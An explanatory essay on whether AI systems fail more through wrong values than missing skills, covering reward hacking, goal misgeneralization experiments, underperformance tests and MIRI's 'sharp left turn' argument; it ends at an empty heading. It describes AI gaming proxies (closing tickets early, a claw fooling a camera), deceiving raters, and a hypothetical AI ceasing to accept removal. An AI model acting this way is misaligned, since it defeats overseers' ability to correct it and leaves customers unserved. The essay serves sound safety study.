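# Whether AI systems fail differently, and more often, in their values than in their capabilities

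## The two kinds of failure and the claims made about them

An AI system can fail because it lacks the skill a task needs, or because it skilfully pursues something its makers did not intend. For example, an internet provider's support assistant, whose job is to resolve customers' problems, might leave two customers without a working connection. The first has a router that keeps dropping its connection. The assistant searches the manuals, suggests three remedies that do not work, and gives up. The second has a fault that the assistant could easily fix using the manual, but it closes the ticket after one message because the company trained it to increase the number of closed tickets.

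The unlucky search is a capability failure, in which the system does badly because it lacks the knowledge or skill the task needs. The early closure is a value-specification failure, caused by a difference between what the system's makers intended and the objective they wrote, the training signal, or the goal the system learned. The count of closed tickets is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the company wants. Talking about a system's "values" or "goals" in this way implies nothing about feelings or desires. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues attribute a goal to a system when its behaviour in some setting amounts to performing a task well, whether or not anything inside the system represents that goal.

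Some failures are hard to classify as one kind or the other. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character the AI company Anthropic intends for its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith trace most foreseeable cases of unsafe or unhelpful behaviour to harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom to turn good values and knowledge into good actions. An assistant lacks this wisdom if it aims to help and knows the manual, yet walks a customer who smells burning plastic through a restart procedure. This is a capability failure because the task requires judgement, though it may look like indifference to the customer.

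The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, draws the line elsewhere. Its chapter on malfunctions has one section on "reliability challenges", such as invented facts and faulty code, and another on "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. This division is based more on severity than on cause, so the early closure of tickets would fall under reliability, along with the failed search.

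### How a language model gets its skills and its values

A language model is a neural network, made of many simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training adjusts those strengths in many small steps, each of which slightly improves the score of the model's output on some measure. No one writes the resulting rules by hand or can simply read them from the trained network.

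In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict what comes next in documents from a large part of the public internet. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why this produces skill. To continue the worked solution of a multiplication problem correctly, a model needs the method of multiplication, and to continue a record of a chess game it needs the rules of chess. Pretraining also produces something closer to character. Predicting the next line in a story or a forum quarrel well depends on what the people in it want and how they tend to behave, so a pretrained model can write in the manner of many people, honest and dishonest. On this account, later training selects and refines one character among them, the Assistant, so the model's values do not come from the last stages alone. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account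 is.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. In the simplest form, the examples are requests paired with good answers, and the model learns to produce similar answers. The internet provider might use ten thousand transcripts from its best support staff.

Reinforcement learning trains a model without examples of good answers. The model writes an answer and receives a score, called the reward. The training procedure then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), people can give the reward directly, or a computer program called the reward function can calculate it. Engineers write some reward functions by hand. For others, they train a second neural network to predict how a person would rate an answer, and use its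 predictions as the reward.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give the details for a language model that they released together with all its training data. An answer to a mathematics problem earns 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not. For computer code they tried two rewards, the share of tests that the program passes and an all-or-nothing score. For ordinary conversation another language model acts as judge and gives a mark between 0 and 1, sometimes with no reference answer to compare against. What drives the learning is the difference between an answer's reward and the average for all answers to the same question:

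advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Suppose the model writes four answers to a problem and one is right. The average reward is 0.25, so the right answer gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25, and training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups. Training can therefore teach only distinctions that affect the reward. If an honest closure and an early one both add one to the count, rewarding the count does not favour the honest one.

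A related method uses comparisons instead of scores. Developers supply two answers to the same request, mark one as better, and train the model to favour it. The choice often reflects a human preference, but it doesn't have to. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering, Ettinger and colleagues took the "better" answer from a strong model and the "worse" one from a model about a fiftieth of its size, assuming that the stronger model would usually do better.

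These stages differ greatly in size. Olmo 3 went through up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining (a token is a word or a piece of one), followed by 100 billion tokens of text chosen to improve mathematics, code and general knowledge. The smaller reasoning version then received about 2.27 million fine-tuning examples, 200,000 comparison pairs and roughly 100,000 requests for reinforcement learning. About 90,000 of the fine-tuning examples, or 4 percent, concern safety. The reinforcement learning requests cover mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, with no separate category for safety. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all training after pretraining and mid-training at 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3 and 37.5 billion for SmolLM3, another open model, which had 8 trillion tokens of pretraining. In both cases that is less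 than one percent of the pretraining text, and most of it also teaches skills. These proportions do not establish how deeply the later training changes a model.

The situations an AI system is used in never exactly match the ones it was trained on, and this difference is called distribution shift. The support assistant, for example, may have been trained on tickets from households in a quiet year and then be used by small businesses in the week after a storm. Its skills and its values both have to carry over to the new situation, and either can fail to do so.

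### Where a value specification can go wrong

Suppose the managers of the internet provider want their customers to have working connections. Things can go wrong at three points between what the managers want and what the assistant does.

The objective as written may be wrong. "Close as many tickets as possible" misstates what the assistant's developers want, and the better the training works, the more faithfully the assistant will pursue it. A longer text helps but creates other problems. *Claude's Constitution* covers honesty, helpfulness, respect for human oversight and much else over many pages, and Askell and Carlsmith expect parts of it to prove unclear, underspecified or even contradictory.

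The measured signal may also be wrong, even when the written objective is sound. Suppose the managers rewrite the instruction as "solve the customer's problem". Nobody in the chat can observe whether the connection will still work next week, so the company rewards the assistant according to the customer's final rating. A friendly, confident but wrong answer earns five stars. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a system that human supervisors rewarded for grabbing a ball with a mechanical claw. It learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, where it only appeared to grip the ball. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend.

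Finally, the assistant may learn a goal that differs from the company's objective even when the company wrote and measured that objective correctly. Suppose technicians check every line a week later, and the assistant earns a reward only for connections that work. The people who played customers during training kept writing until the fault was gone, and then they stopped. "Fix the connection" and "get the customer to stop writing" therefore earned the same rewards. Real customers are busier and give up sooner. An assistant that learned the second goal will do well in training and then, after launch, send people long questionnaires until they go away. This is called goal misgeneralization. The system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Researchers at Anthropic start from a similar hypothesis in their work on how models generalize.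 They suggest that example answers can leave open which principle they illustrate, especially when the principle is complex.

Shah and colleagues describe the same failures as gaps between three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind, the design objective is the scoring rule they actually use, and the revealed objective is whatever best describes the system's behaviour. A gap between the ideal and design objectives is called outer misalignment, and a gap between the design and revealed objectives is called inner misalignment. Bad instructions and bad measurements both count as outer misalignment. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) includes still more in that category, because it treats the training environment and training algorithm as parts of the specification, along with the reward. Instruction and measurement are still worth separating because they need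 different repairs. The managers can fix a bad instruction in an afternoon by rewriting it, while fixing a bad measurement may require follow-up calls, line tests or a different kind of judge. Fixing one kind of failure also doesn't prevent the others. Bengio and colleagues stress that a misspecified objective and a misgeneralized goal can occur together, and that either alone is enough to produce a system with the wrong aims.

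### Four claims that are often run together

Someone who thinks value failures deserve special attention may mean that they differ in kind from capability failures, that they happen more often, that they do more harm when they happen, or that trained values are easier to damage than trained skills. People often treat an argument for one of these claims as if it supported another. The example of the support assistant shows how much the claims differ.

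Two failures differ in kind when they have different causes and remedies. With a better database of faults to search, the assistant will find more fixes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists retrieval from an external source like this among the ways to make AI systems more reliable. The database won't stop the assistant from closing tickets early, because it doesn't close them for lack of information. The two failures could differ in this way even if early closures happened once in ten thousand tickets, made the customer send one extra message, and grew no more common when engineers retrained the system.

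The claim about frequency concerns only how many failures of each kind occur. If the assistant closes 50 of every 1,000 tickets too early and fails to find the fix in 10, its value failures are five times as common as its capability failures. The value failures may still do less harm, if an early closure delays a customer by ten minutes and a wrong fix wipes the settings of a whole office. The two faults may not even differ in kind. If both come from sparse training data, one more batch of good transcripts could correct both.

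If the numbers are reversed, with 50 missing fixes and a single early closure, value failures are rare but much worse. When the assistant cannot find a fix, it tells the customer and passes the case to a technician. When it closes a ticket early, the company's records show a solved problem and nobody looks again. This time, the line that stays dead for a month carries an elderly customer's emergency alarm. Shah and colleagues argue more generally that a system that breaks down or acts at random usually achieves little, whereas one that stays competent can push steadily in the wrong direction. Their argument concerns the damage per failure. They say that little can be learned about how likely such failures are in practice from their own examples, many of which were built to show the effect.

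The claim about damage to trained values concerns what happens when someone changes the model. Suppose the company fine-tunes its assistant on a new range of routers and compares the assistant's work on 100 tickets before and after the fine-tuning.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets that fail because the assistant cannot find the fix | 20 | 21 |
| Tickets the assistant closes early with the fix in reach | 1 | 10 |

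The update barely affected the assistant's skill but seriously damaged its conduct, so in that sense its values were more fragile. A company that never updates its assistant would avoid this problem. Capability failures are still twice as common as value failures, though, and the table doesn't show which do more harm.

The answers affect where safety effort should go. If value failures share their causes with capability failures, general progress in AI will reduce both, and work aimed only at values is largely redundant. If the two differ in kind, general progress may leave value failures unchanged or make them worse. Ngo and colleagues illustrate this with a system that plans using two learned parts, one that predicts what an action will lead to and one that scores the predicted outcome. Better prediction reduces blunders, but if the scoring part has a consistent bias, it also makes the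 system more effective at reaching the wrong outcome. For example, a support assistant that gets better at predicting which customers won't complain can close their tickets without resolving them.

The expected damage from a type of failure is its frequency multiplied by the harm it does each time. One ticket closed early that wastes 100 hours does more damage than 50 missing fixes that waste an hour each. A manager who reads a random sample of tickets will soon notice a common fault but will probably miss a rare, serious one, so guarding against rare faults requires a deliberate search and some way to stop the system. If values are fragile, testing before release would not be enough, and developers would have to repeat the test after every round of fine-tuning.

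Some measures are useful whichever claims are true. Askell and Carlsmith ask current Claude models to prioritize not undermining human oversight, even over their broader ethical principles, because training is imperfect and any given version could have harmful values or mistaken views. People who can inspect and correct a system can catch both a wrong remedy and a false closure. How a developer should divide the rest of its effort between more skilful models and better-specified values depends on which of the four claims hold.

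## How to tell a wrong goal from missing skill

When the support assistant closes a ticket and the connection is still dead, the company's records may look the same whether the assistant could not find the fix or was never trying to. Two definitions from 2022 offer ways to tell these cases apart when a trained system meets a new situation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues compare how well the system's behavior is explained by the pursuit of some goal and by an unoptimized rule. Shah and colleagues ask what the system could do after a little more training.

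### Comparing an agent with a device

Langosco and colleagues start from a trajectory, the record of what a system did in one trial. They calculate how probable the trajectory is under two hypotheses. Under the agent hypothesis the system pursues some reward, though nobody knows which. Under the device hypothesis it follows a rule for choosing actions that no one has optimized for any reward. Each hypothesis covers many possibilities, so they add these up, weighting each by its plausibility before the trial:

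agent probability = sum over rewards of (weight of the reward × probability of the trajectory for an agent pursuing it)

device probability = sum over rules of (weight of the rule × probability of the trajectory under it)

A failure is goal misgeneralization if the system earns little of the intended reward in the new situation and its trajectories are, on average, more probable under the agent hypothesis than under the device hypothesis. If the device hypothesis fits better, it is a capability failure.

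Suppose a robot makes ten moves in a maze of 100 squares, any of which could be its goal. It is either an agent that moves correctly towards its goal 90 percent of the time or a device that moves at random in one of four directions. If all ten moves lead to the north-east corner, an agent with that goal would produce them with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Giving each possible goal a weight of 1/100 reduces this to 0.0035. The random device would produce the same moves with probability 0.25¹⁰, about one in a million, so the agent hypothesis explains them more than 3,000 times better. If the reward was in the south-west corner, the robot has a wrong goal. But if no more than five of its moves lead towards any one square, the random device explains the path at least 39 times better, and the robot is missing the skill to navigate the maze.

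Langosco and colleagues checked the method on a small grid with four kinds of trajectory. The two middle columns give negative logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | Agent hypothesis | Device hypothesis | Probability that the system is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in the training layout | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the goal's old position after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
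| Gets stuck after the start moves | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal from any start | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method requires a list of possible goals, with a weight for each. On the grid, every open square was a possible goal. Nobody has such a list for a video game, let alone for a language model. Langosco and colleagues also concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. In their video-game experiments, they watched the agent and proposed a likely goal.

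The definition also doesn't specify how little reward counts as "low". An assistant that fixes half of all faults does badly compared with a perfect one but well compared with no assistant. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) suggest two reference points that could help: the value people would get if nobody deployed the system, and the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want.

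### Tuning the system to the intended task

Shah and colleagues first define capability. They count a model as capable of a task in some setting if tuning it to do the task well there is quick compared with training a model from scratch. Tuning may mean rewording the instructions or fine-tuning on a small amount of data. If adding the sentence "test the line before you close the ticket" makes the support assistant fix the faults it used to leave, it already had the skill. If the company needs thousands of new transcripts to get the same result, the assistant probably lacked the skill.

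Shah and colleagues attribute goals to a model from its behaviour, counting only tasks that it already performs well without tuning. A failure is goal misgeneralization if, in the new situation, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. For their own examples, they also wanted the other goal to be a non-trivial task on which the model scores close to the best possible. Without some such condition, any mistake could count as success at the goal of making that mistake.

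The two definitions differ on a system that competently does the wrong thing because it can't do the right thing. Suppose a delivery robot trained only in bungalows now works in blocks of flats. It can't climb stairs, so it leaves every parcel at the nearest ground-floor door. Under Langosco's definition this is goal misgeneralization, because the robot acts purposefully but earns little reward. Under Shah's it is a capability failure, because quick tuning won't teach the robot to climb. Shah's definition is more useful to an engineer, who needs to know whether to correct the robot's goal or rebuild its legs. A newer definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) is closer to Langosco's, since it requires that the system robustly pursue some other goal and do very poorly on the intended one.

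Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional, and it doesn't precisely define "quickly" or "well". Tuning can also teach a skill as well as reveal one, so success after fifty examples of line tests may not show whether the assistant already had the skill. The comparison with training from scratch helps, but some cases will fall in between.

### The coin and the end of the level

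The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only thing that earns points. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

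An agent that only runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so counting coins is not enough to show that it is pursuing them. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and tested their agent with an invisible coin. It earned almost the same reward as with a visible one, which suggests that it had been picking up coins only by chance. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues compared a trained agent with a simple script that moved right and jumped at random. Across 50,000 levels, the agent got the coin in 59.13 percent and the script in 55.50 percent. They think the agent may have done slightly better because it avoided monsters and holes. Langosco and colleagues' agents, however, missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so the coin may have attracted them slightly.

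None of this shows that the agent could have fetched the coin if it had been aiming for it, as Shah's definition requires. The best evidence that it could comes from small additions to training. Langosco and colleagues varied how often the coin was randomly placed during training, and found that doing so in just 2 percent of levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of it. In Shah's version, agents that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in it. Armstrong and colleagues used their company's proprietary method to produce two candidate goals, and a person picked the right one. After 100,000 more training steps, compared with the original 200 million, the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels. Such small additions would hardly have been enough to teach the game from scratch, so the agents mostly lacked information about which goal to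 pursue.

It is harder to say which goal the agent learned. The agent in Langosco's experiment had two learned parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated how much reward would follow. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, the actor moved it through to the other side, even though the critic's estimate fell. The actor's moves fit the goal "move right", while the critic's estimates fit "get to the wall", and neither is the goal of fetching the coin. The definitions can therefore show that a goal is wrong without showing which wrong goal it is, and behaviour alone may never be enough to identify it.

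### The gem, the line and the limits of eyesight

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102, excluding trials where it had to cross the line to reach the gem). If the designers wanted lines, the agent had the wrong goal. It could still find its way through the maze, though it occasionally got stuck in a corner.

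In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that the software shrinks each picture before passing it to the agent, which made the line invisible about half the time but the gem only about 20 percent of the time. An agent may therefore have failed to choose the line because it couldn't see it. When they rebuilt the maze so that both objects were always visible, their first agent still preferred the gem.

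They then trained more than 1,000 agents and measured skill separately from preference. A trained agent reached one of the objects in about 4 steps, whereas an agent moving at random needed 96. Most agents kept this skill, but their preferences varied with the colours available and even with the random seed, the number that sets a training run's starting conditions. Given a green line and a yellow gem, many agents took the line and others took the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace this mainly to how the agents see. A screen makes yellow by combining red and green light, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either colour channel. Agents that relied on the green channel probably went for the green line, and those that relied on the red channel probably went for the gem. Someone could describe an agent of the second kind as wanting things that are bright in the red channel, or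 as having poor colour vision. The tuning test can only partly settle which description is right, because an agent that receives all three channels can learn to use another one, but no tuning can help an agent find an object that disappears from the picture.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, provide better evidence that agents like these have stable preferences. They trained 108 agents to fetch objects of particular shapes and colours, then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, most of which it had never encountered together. For each agent, they fitted a single ranking of the objects to three quarters of its choices. These rankings correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs, although nothing in the training required such consistency. The agents also kept some of their preference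 for features of an earlier goal after training on a new one. Shape usually influenced them more than colour, which is the reverse of Langosco's result and suggests that it is risky to infer an agent's goal from a single test.

### The flipped view and the misleading partner

Shah and colleagues produced both kinds of failure in one agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, an expert partner often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow the partner.

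When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they kept the view normal but replaced the expert with a partner that always chose wrong spheres, the agent still got around the obstacles well, and it followed the partner from one penalty to the next. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. Following the misleading partner earned a substantial negative score, so in this case the agent's intact skill made the outcome worse.

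Both definitions classify the flipped view as a capability failure. The misleading partner is harder to classify. It looks like a case of a wrong goal, especially because the agent received its past rewards as input and so had the information it needed to change course. But the intended behaviour was to notice the penalties, stop following and explore, which takes more than steering around obstacles. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the diagnosis depends on how quickly the agent could have learned to leave a bad guide. They mention training with a wider range of partners as a remedy but do not report retraining this agent, so the answer is unknown.

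### Tests in language models

Shah and colleagues also tested Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten example dialogues in which a computer asked for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. Gopher asked the right number of questions when an expression had one or three unknowns, but it still asked a question when there were none. When asked for the value of 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the correct answer after the user responded. Gopher could do the sum, but it had learned from the examples to ask at least one question before answering.

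Their other case is less certain. InstructGPT, which its developers trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and carried this over to harmful ones. But the developers had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so the raters may have rewarded such answers. Either way, the model had the skill to answer differently. The definitions don't settle whether the reward was wrong or the model drew the wrong lesson from a correct one.

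*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a more recent grid test, in which a language model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The model succeeded every time, but its movements were also influenced when the researchers added useless objects that looked like goals. They suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of games in its training data, and that the instructions do not always override this. Langosco and colleagues had seen something similar in an agent rewarded for opening chests. It trained where keys were scarce, and when keys became plentiful it collected all of them before opening the last chest, though it needed only half.

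Clean demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in language models are still rare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates it with the coin agent. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces broad bad behaviour, as a related case of unintended generalization. One difficulty is that nobody knows exactly which goals are left open by training on a large part of the internet, whereas the designers of a maze know this about their own training setup.

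### When better prediction makes the result worse

The planning system that Ngo and colleagues describe generates many possible sequences of actions. It uses a transition model to predict where each would lead and a reward model to score the results, then prefers the sequences with the highest total score.

Suppose the support assistant works this way, and its reward model gives a point whenever a customer stops writing. It can send a new router, which fixes the connection for 80 percent of customers, who then stop writing. Or it can send a long questionnaire, which makes 95 percent stop writing but leaves only 5 percent with a working connection. An assistant with a poor transition model might predict that the questionnaire would make only half of the customers stop writing, so it sends the router. After an upgrade it correctly predicts 95 percent and sends the questionnaire, and the share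 of customers with a working connection drops from 80 percent to 5 percent. The same upgrade would also stop it from sending routers that don't fit the customer's line, so it would have fewer capability failures but more value failures.

If the reward model is sound, better prediction helps. This argument applies most clearly to systems that have separate parts for predicting and scoring. Many systems have only one network, and Ngo and colleagues say it is an open question how much such networks plan internally. They add that a more capable model may understand what its developers want, but this does not make it adopt that goal, because training selects for high reward and for features such as simplicity.

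*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a case in which wrong goals and missing skill are not strictly separate. Its agents propose targets to themselves and then estimate whether they can reach them, which takes skill because they have to know what they can do and how. A better estimator therefore reduces both kinds of failure, since it makes the agent less likely to favour problematic targets. This remedy works when the bad targets are unreachable, but it would not rule out the questionnaire, which is entirely feasible.

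### Cases near the line

An AI can misunderstand what its operator wants and still be aligned by the definition in Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), which requires only that the AI is trying to do what the operator wants. Christiano calls this property "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP. In his example, an assistant buys apples because it thinks the operator likes them, when the operator actually prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned. It is mistaken about the operator's preference, and more knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

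By Shah's definition, the same purchase could be goal misgeneralization, because the assistant could easily buy oranges but doesn't, and its behaviour fits the goal of buying apples. Shah and colleagues describe a similar mistake by a program that books flights. The program infers from a customer's past choices how she weighs price, stops and night-time travel, but several sets of weights explain those choices equally well. It happens to settle on one in which she likes expensive night flights, so it books the worst flight available. They call this a misgeneralized goal, though someone could equally say that the program is trying to serve the customer and is wrong about her tastes.

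A system's response to correction is better evidence than the mistake itself of whether it has a wrong goal or a mistaken belief. Christiano expects an aligned assistant to try to clarify what the operator wants, for example by deciding whether to interrupt them to ask about apples or oranges. An assistant that switches to oranges as soon as it learns the operator wants them had a mistaken belief, while one that keeps buying apples has a different goal. Christiano calls his definition of alignment "extremely imprecise" because it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine. He also doubts that the idea applies to systems too simple to recognize their operator, which would leave the coin agent neither aligned nor misaligned.

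Other systems could do better but do not. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual score − score of random choices) ÷ (score with full use of its abilities − score of random choices)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately the model estimated heights when that was its only task, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it worked equally carefully throughout. If random choices give 15 centimetres and careful work would give 18, a model that manages 16.5 is halfway between them and has a goal-directedness of 0.5. All eight models took fewer measurements per block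 when measuring was part of a larger task, and most of them built worse towers as a result. One model noted that it should probably measure each block several times, then carried on with a single measurement. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but its towers still fell short of the simulated ones.

The models did not lack skill in the ordinary sense, because they measured more accurately when measuring was the whole task. But it isn't clear that they had a wrong goal either. Shah's definition requires some other goal that the behaviour achieves, and "build a mediocre tower" is a poor candidate. Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly. If so, the models had another goal, and the failure comes from a wrong goal. Otherwise, they may have been bad at combining skills, which would make it a capability failure,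 although their logs nearly always contained a sensible plan.

Such cases make it risky to infer a missing skill from a failed test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows cognitive science's distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance on a particular occasion. A child, for example, may fail a test about other people's beliefs because the wording confuses her. To address this, *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) first measures models without the instruction it uses to test for selective underperformance. Under these reference conditions, seven models answered between 79.1 and 89.1 percent of hazardous questions correctly. If the same models score much lower with the instruction, ignorance is an unlikely explanation.

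A more basic objection is that the distinction disappears when the designers want competence itself. The makers of a chess program want it to win, so every improvement in its play also brings it closer to their intentions. Shah's definition can still separate the failures. If a program loses because it can't calculate five moves ahead, and no quick tuning will improve it, the failure is one of capability. A program has learned the wrong goal if it passes up checkmate to capture a queen and a few examples would correct it. The objection is stronger against the claim that the two kinds of failure always need different remedies, since training on more varied games might fix both.

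A wrong goal is hardest to tell from a missing skill when the task is to give a single answer. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train small language models on questions about what characters in a story believe. Accuracy rose on stories like those in training, but the models did no better than before on a different set of questions. They had probably learned to exploit patterns in the templates behind the training stories. This could be a skill they never acquired or a goal of matching templates. Shah and colleagues see a wrong goal in a similar case, where image classifiers look for a ruler in the photograph instead of a tumour. Langosco and colleagues concede that the two kinds of failure are hard to separate outside reinforcement learning.

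*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) distinguishes a shortcut in the goal from a shortcut in the policy, the rule a system uses to choose its actions. When the walls of a maze move, an agent with a shortcut policy repeats the turns that used to work and runs into the walls, while an agent with a shortcut goal finds a new route to the wrong place. A classifier that outputs one word gives an observer no route to watch, and so much less evidence for telling a wrong goal from a missing skill.

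## Why the world corrects mistaken beliefs but may not correct mistaken values

Suppose the support assistant starts work with two faults. It believes that restarting the router fixes a damaged cable, and it wants closed tickets instead of working connections. The false belief hinders it whatever it wants, because customers with damaged cables write back and their tickets reopen. But when a customer gives up and the assistant closes the ticket, it has succeeded by its own standard, so the wrong goal doesn't hinder it.

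Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) builds a general argument on this difference in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. He concludes that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far". To generalize is to carry over to situations unlike those in training, and alignment here means having the values the developers intended. Other researchers argue the opposite, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities.

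### The argument step by step

A system that plans can rate each action open to it with a sum:

value of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × worth of the outcome)

An AI system's beliefs determine how likely it thinks each outcome is, and its values determine how much each outcome is worth to it. A mistake in either can lead to the same bad choice. Suppose a support assistant expects a restart to fix the connection for 90 percent of customers, but it works for only 40 percent. The assistant can measure that gap without anyone's help. Suppose it also assigns a value of 1 to a closed ticket and 0 to a working connection. Even a million tickets would not show that those values are wrong, because the values don't predict anything.

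Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. An agent with almost any goal does worse if it has false beliefs about the things that affect that goal.
2. The resulting failures show up in what the agent observes, so it can correct them without a teacher who knows the right answer.
3. The world is only one way, so these corrections push agents with very different goals towards the same beliefs.
4. A wrong goal makes no prediction fail, and no plan fail as judged by that goal.
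5. Many different goals are consistent and stable, and nothing in the world outside human minds favours the intended one.
6. Information about the intended goal has to come from people, who make mistakes and can be fooled.

If this is right, an AI working in situations very different from those it was trained in will keep correcting its beliefs, but its values will improve only as far as people improve them.

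Beliefs are easier to correct in some fields than in others. Steven Byrnes, who works on neuroscience and AI safety, points out in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) that chess, formal mathematics and computer code have nearly perfect external checks, while law, military strategy and economics do not. An AI could hold a false theory of inflation for years without being clearly refuted, so the difference between how the world corrects beliefs and how it corrects values is partly one of degree.

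Yudkowsky distrusts human feedback as a source of values for two reasons. People who rate answers make predictable errors, so the model that best predicts their ratings will predict the errors too. A system can also earn a high rating by deceiving the rater, as the mechanical claw did when it only appeared to grip the ball.

In *A Central AI Alignment Problem*, Nate Soares (2022), Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, compares general skill to a well that many kinds of training lead into, because they all teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking. Those lessons don't determine what the system uses its skill for. Soares argues that growing skill can also break values that seemed secure. He imagines a company that trains an AI in many video games, where it learns not to persuade itself that bad outcomes are unlikely and to let certain characters remove it from a game. Later it becomes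 able to master whole sciences without special training, a change Soares calls the "sharp left turn". He expects the AI to keep avoiding wishful thinking, which spoils almost any plan, but to stop accepting removal, because that also spoils almost any plan.

This part of the argument is hard to test. If it is right, AI systems will look well behaved until the turn, so their good behaviour today is weak evidence for or against it. Soares concedes that sceptics may therefore remain sceptical until it is too late, which he calls an inconvenient property of his view. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind.

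### Almost any task teaches skill

One reason for the asymmetry is that training can teach a model skills even when the data or the task is wrong. Suppose a developer wants a model to memorize weather records but trains it on the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake. The model will be poor at reciting weather records, but it will learn Spanish, a good deal of geography and how to follow a long text. Similarly, a model that earns its reward by tricking the program that checks its mathematics has to learn how that program works.

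When a task for teaching values is faulty, the rest of the model's training doesn't correct the error. If raters slightly prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones, training makes the model more agreeable, and learning from other text, such as the Spanish Wikipedia, doesn't make it more sincere.

The intended values may even lower a model's reward on unrelated tasks. Suppose a model is trained on millions of calculus problems, and in half of its answers it also reflects on whether this is a good use of its time. The reflection takes some effort away from the math, so these answers are right 99 percent of the time, while the others are always right. The average reward is 0.995. By the advantage formula given earlier, answers without reflection have an average advantage of +0.005 and answers with it −0.005. Over enough problems, this small difference could train away the habit of reflection,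 even though the developers only meant to teach calculus.

Broad skill seems to require a broad range of tasks, so the claim that almost any task teaches general skill is too strong. The small language models that learned to exploit story templates got better at their training stories but not at understanding other minds. Byrnes had also heard that early models trained to reason about science and mathematics got slightly worse at poetry. But the mechanism requires only that tasks that help build general skill are plentiful and work even when sloppily designed, whereas a task that rewards exactly the intended values is difficult to build.

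### The rule about logarithms and the taste for flattery

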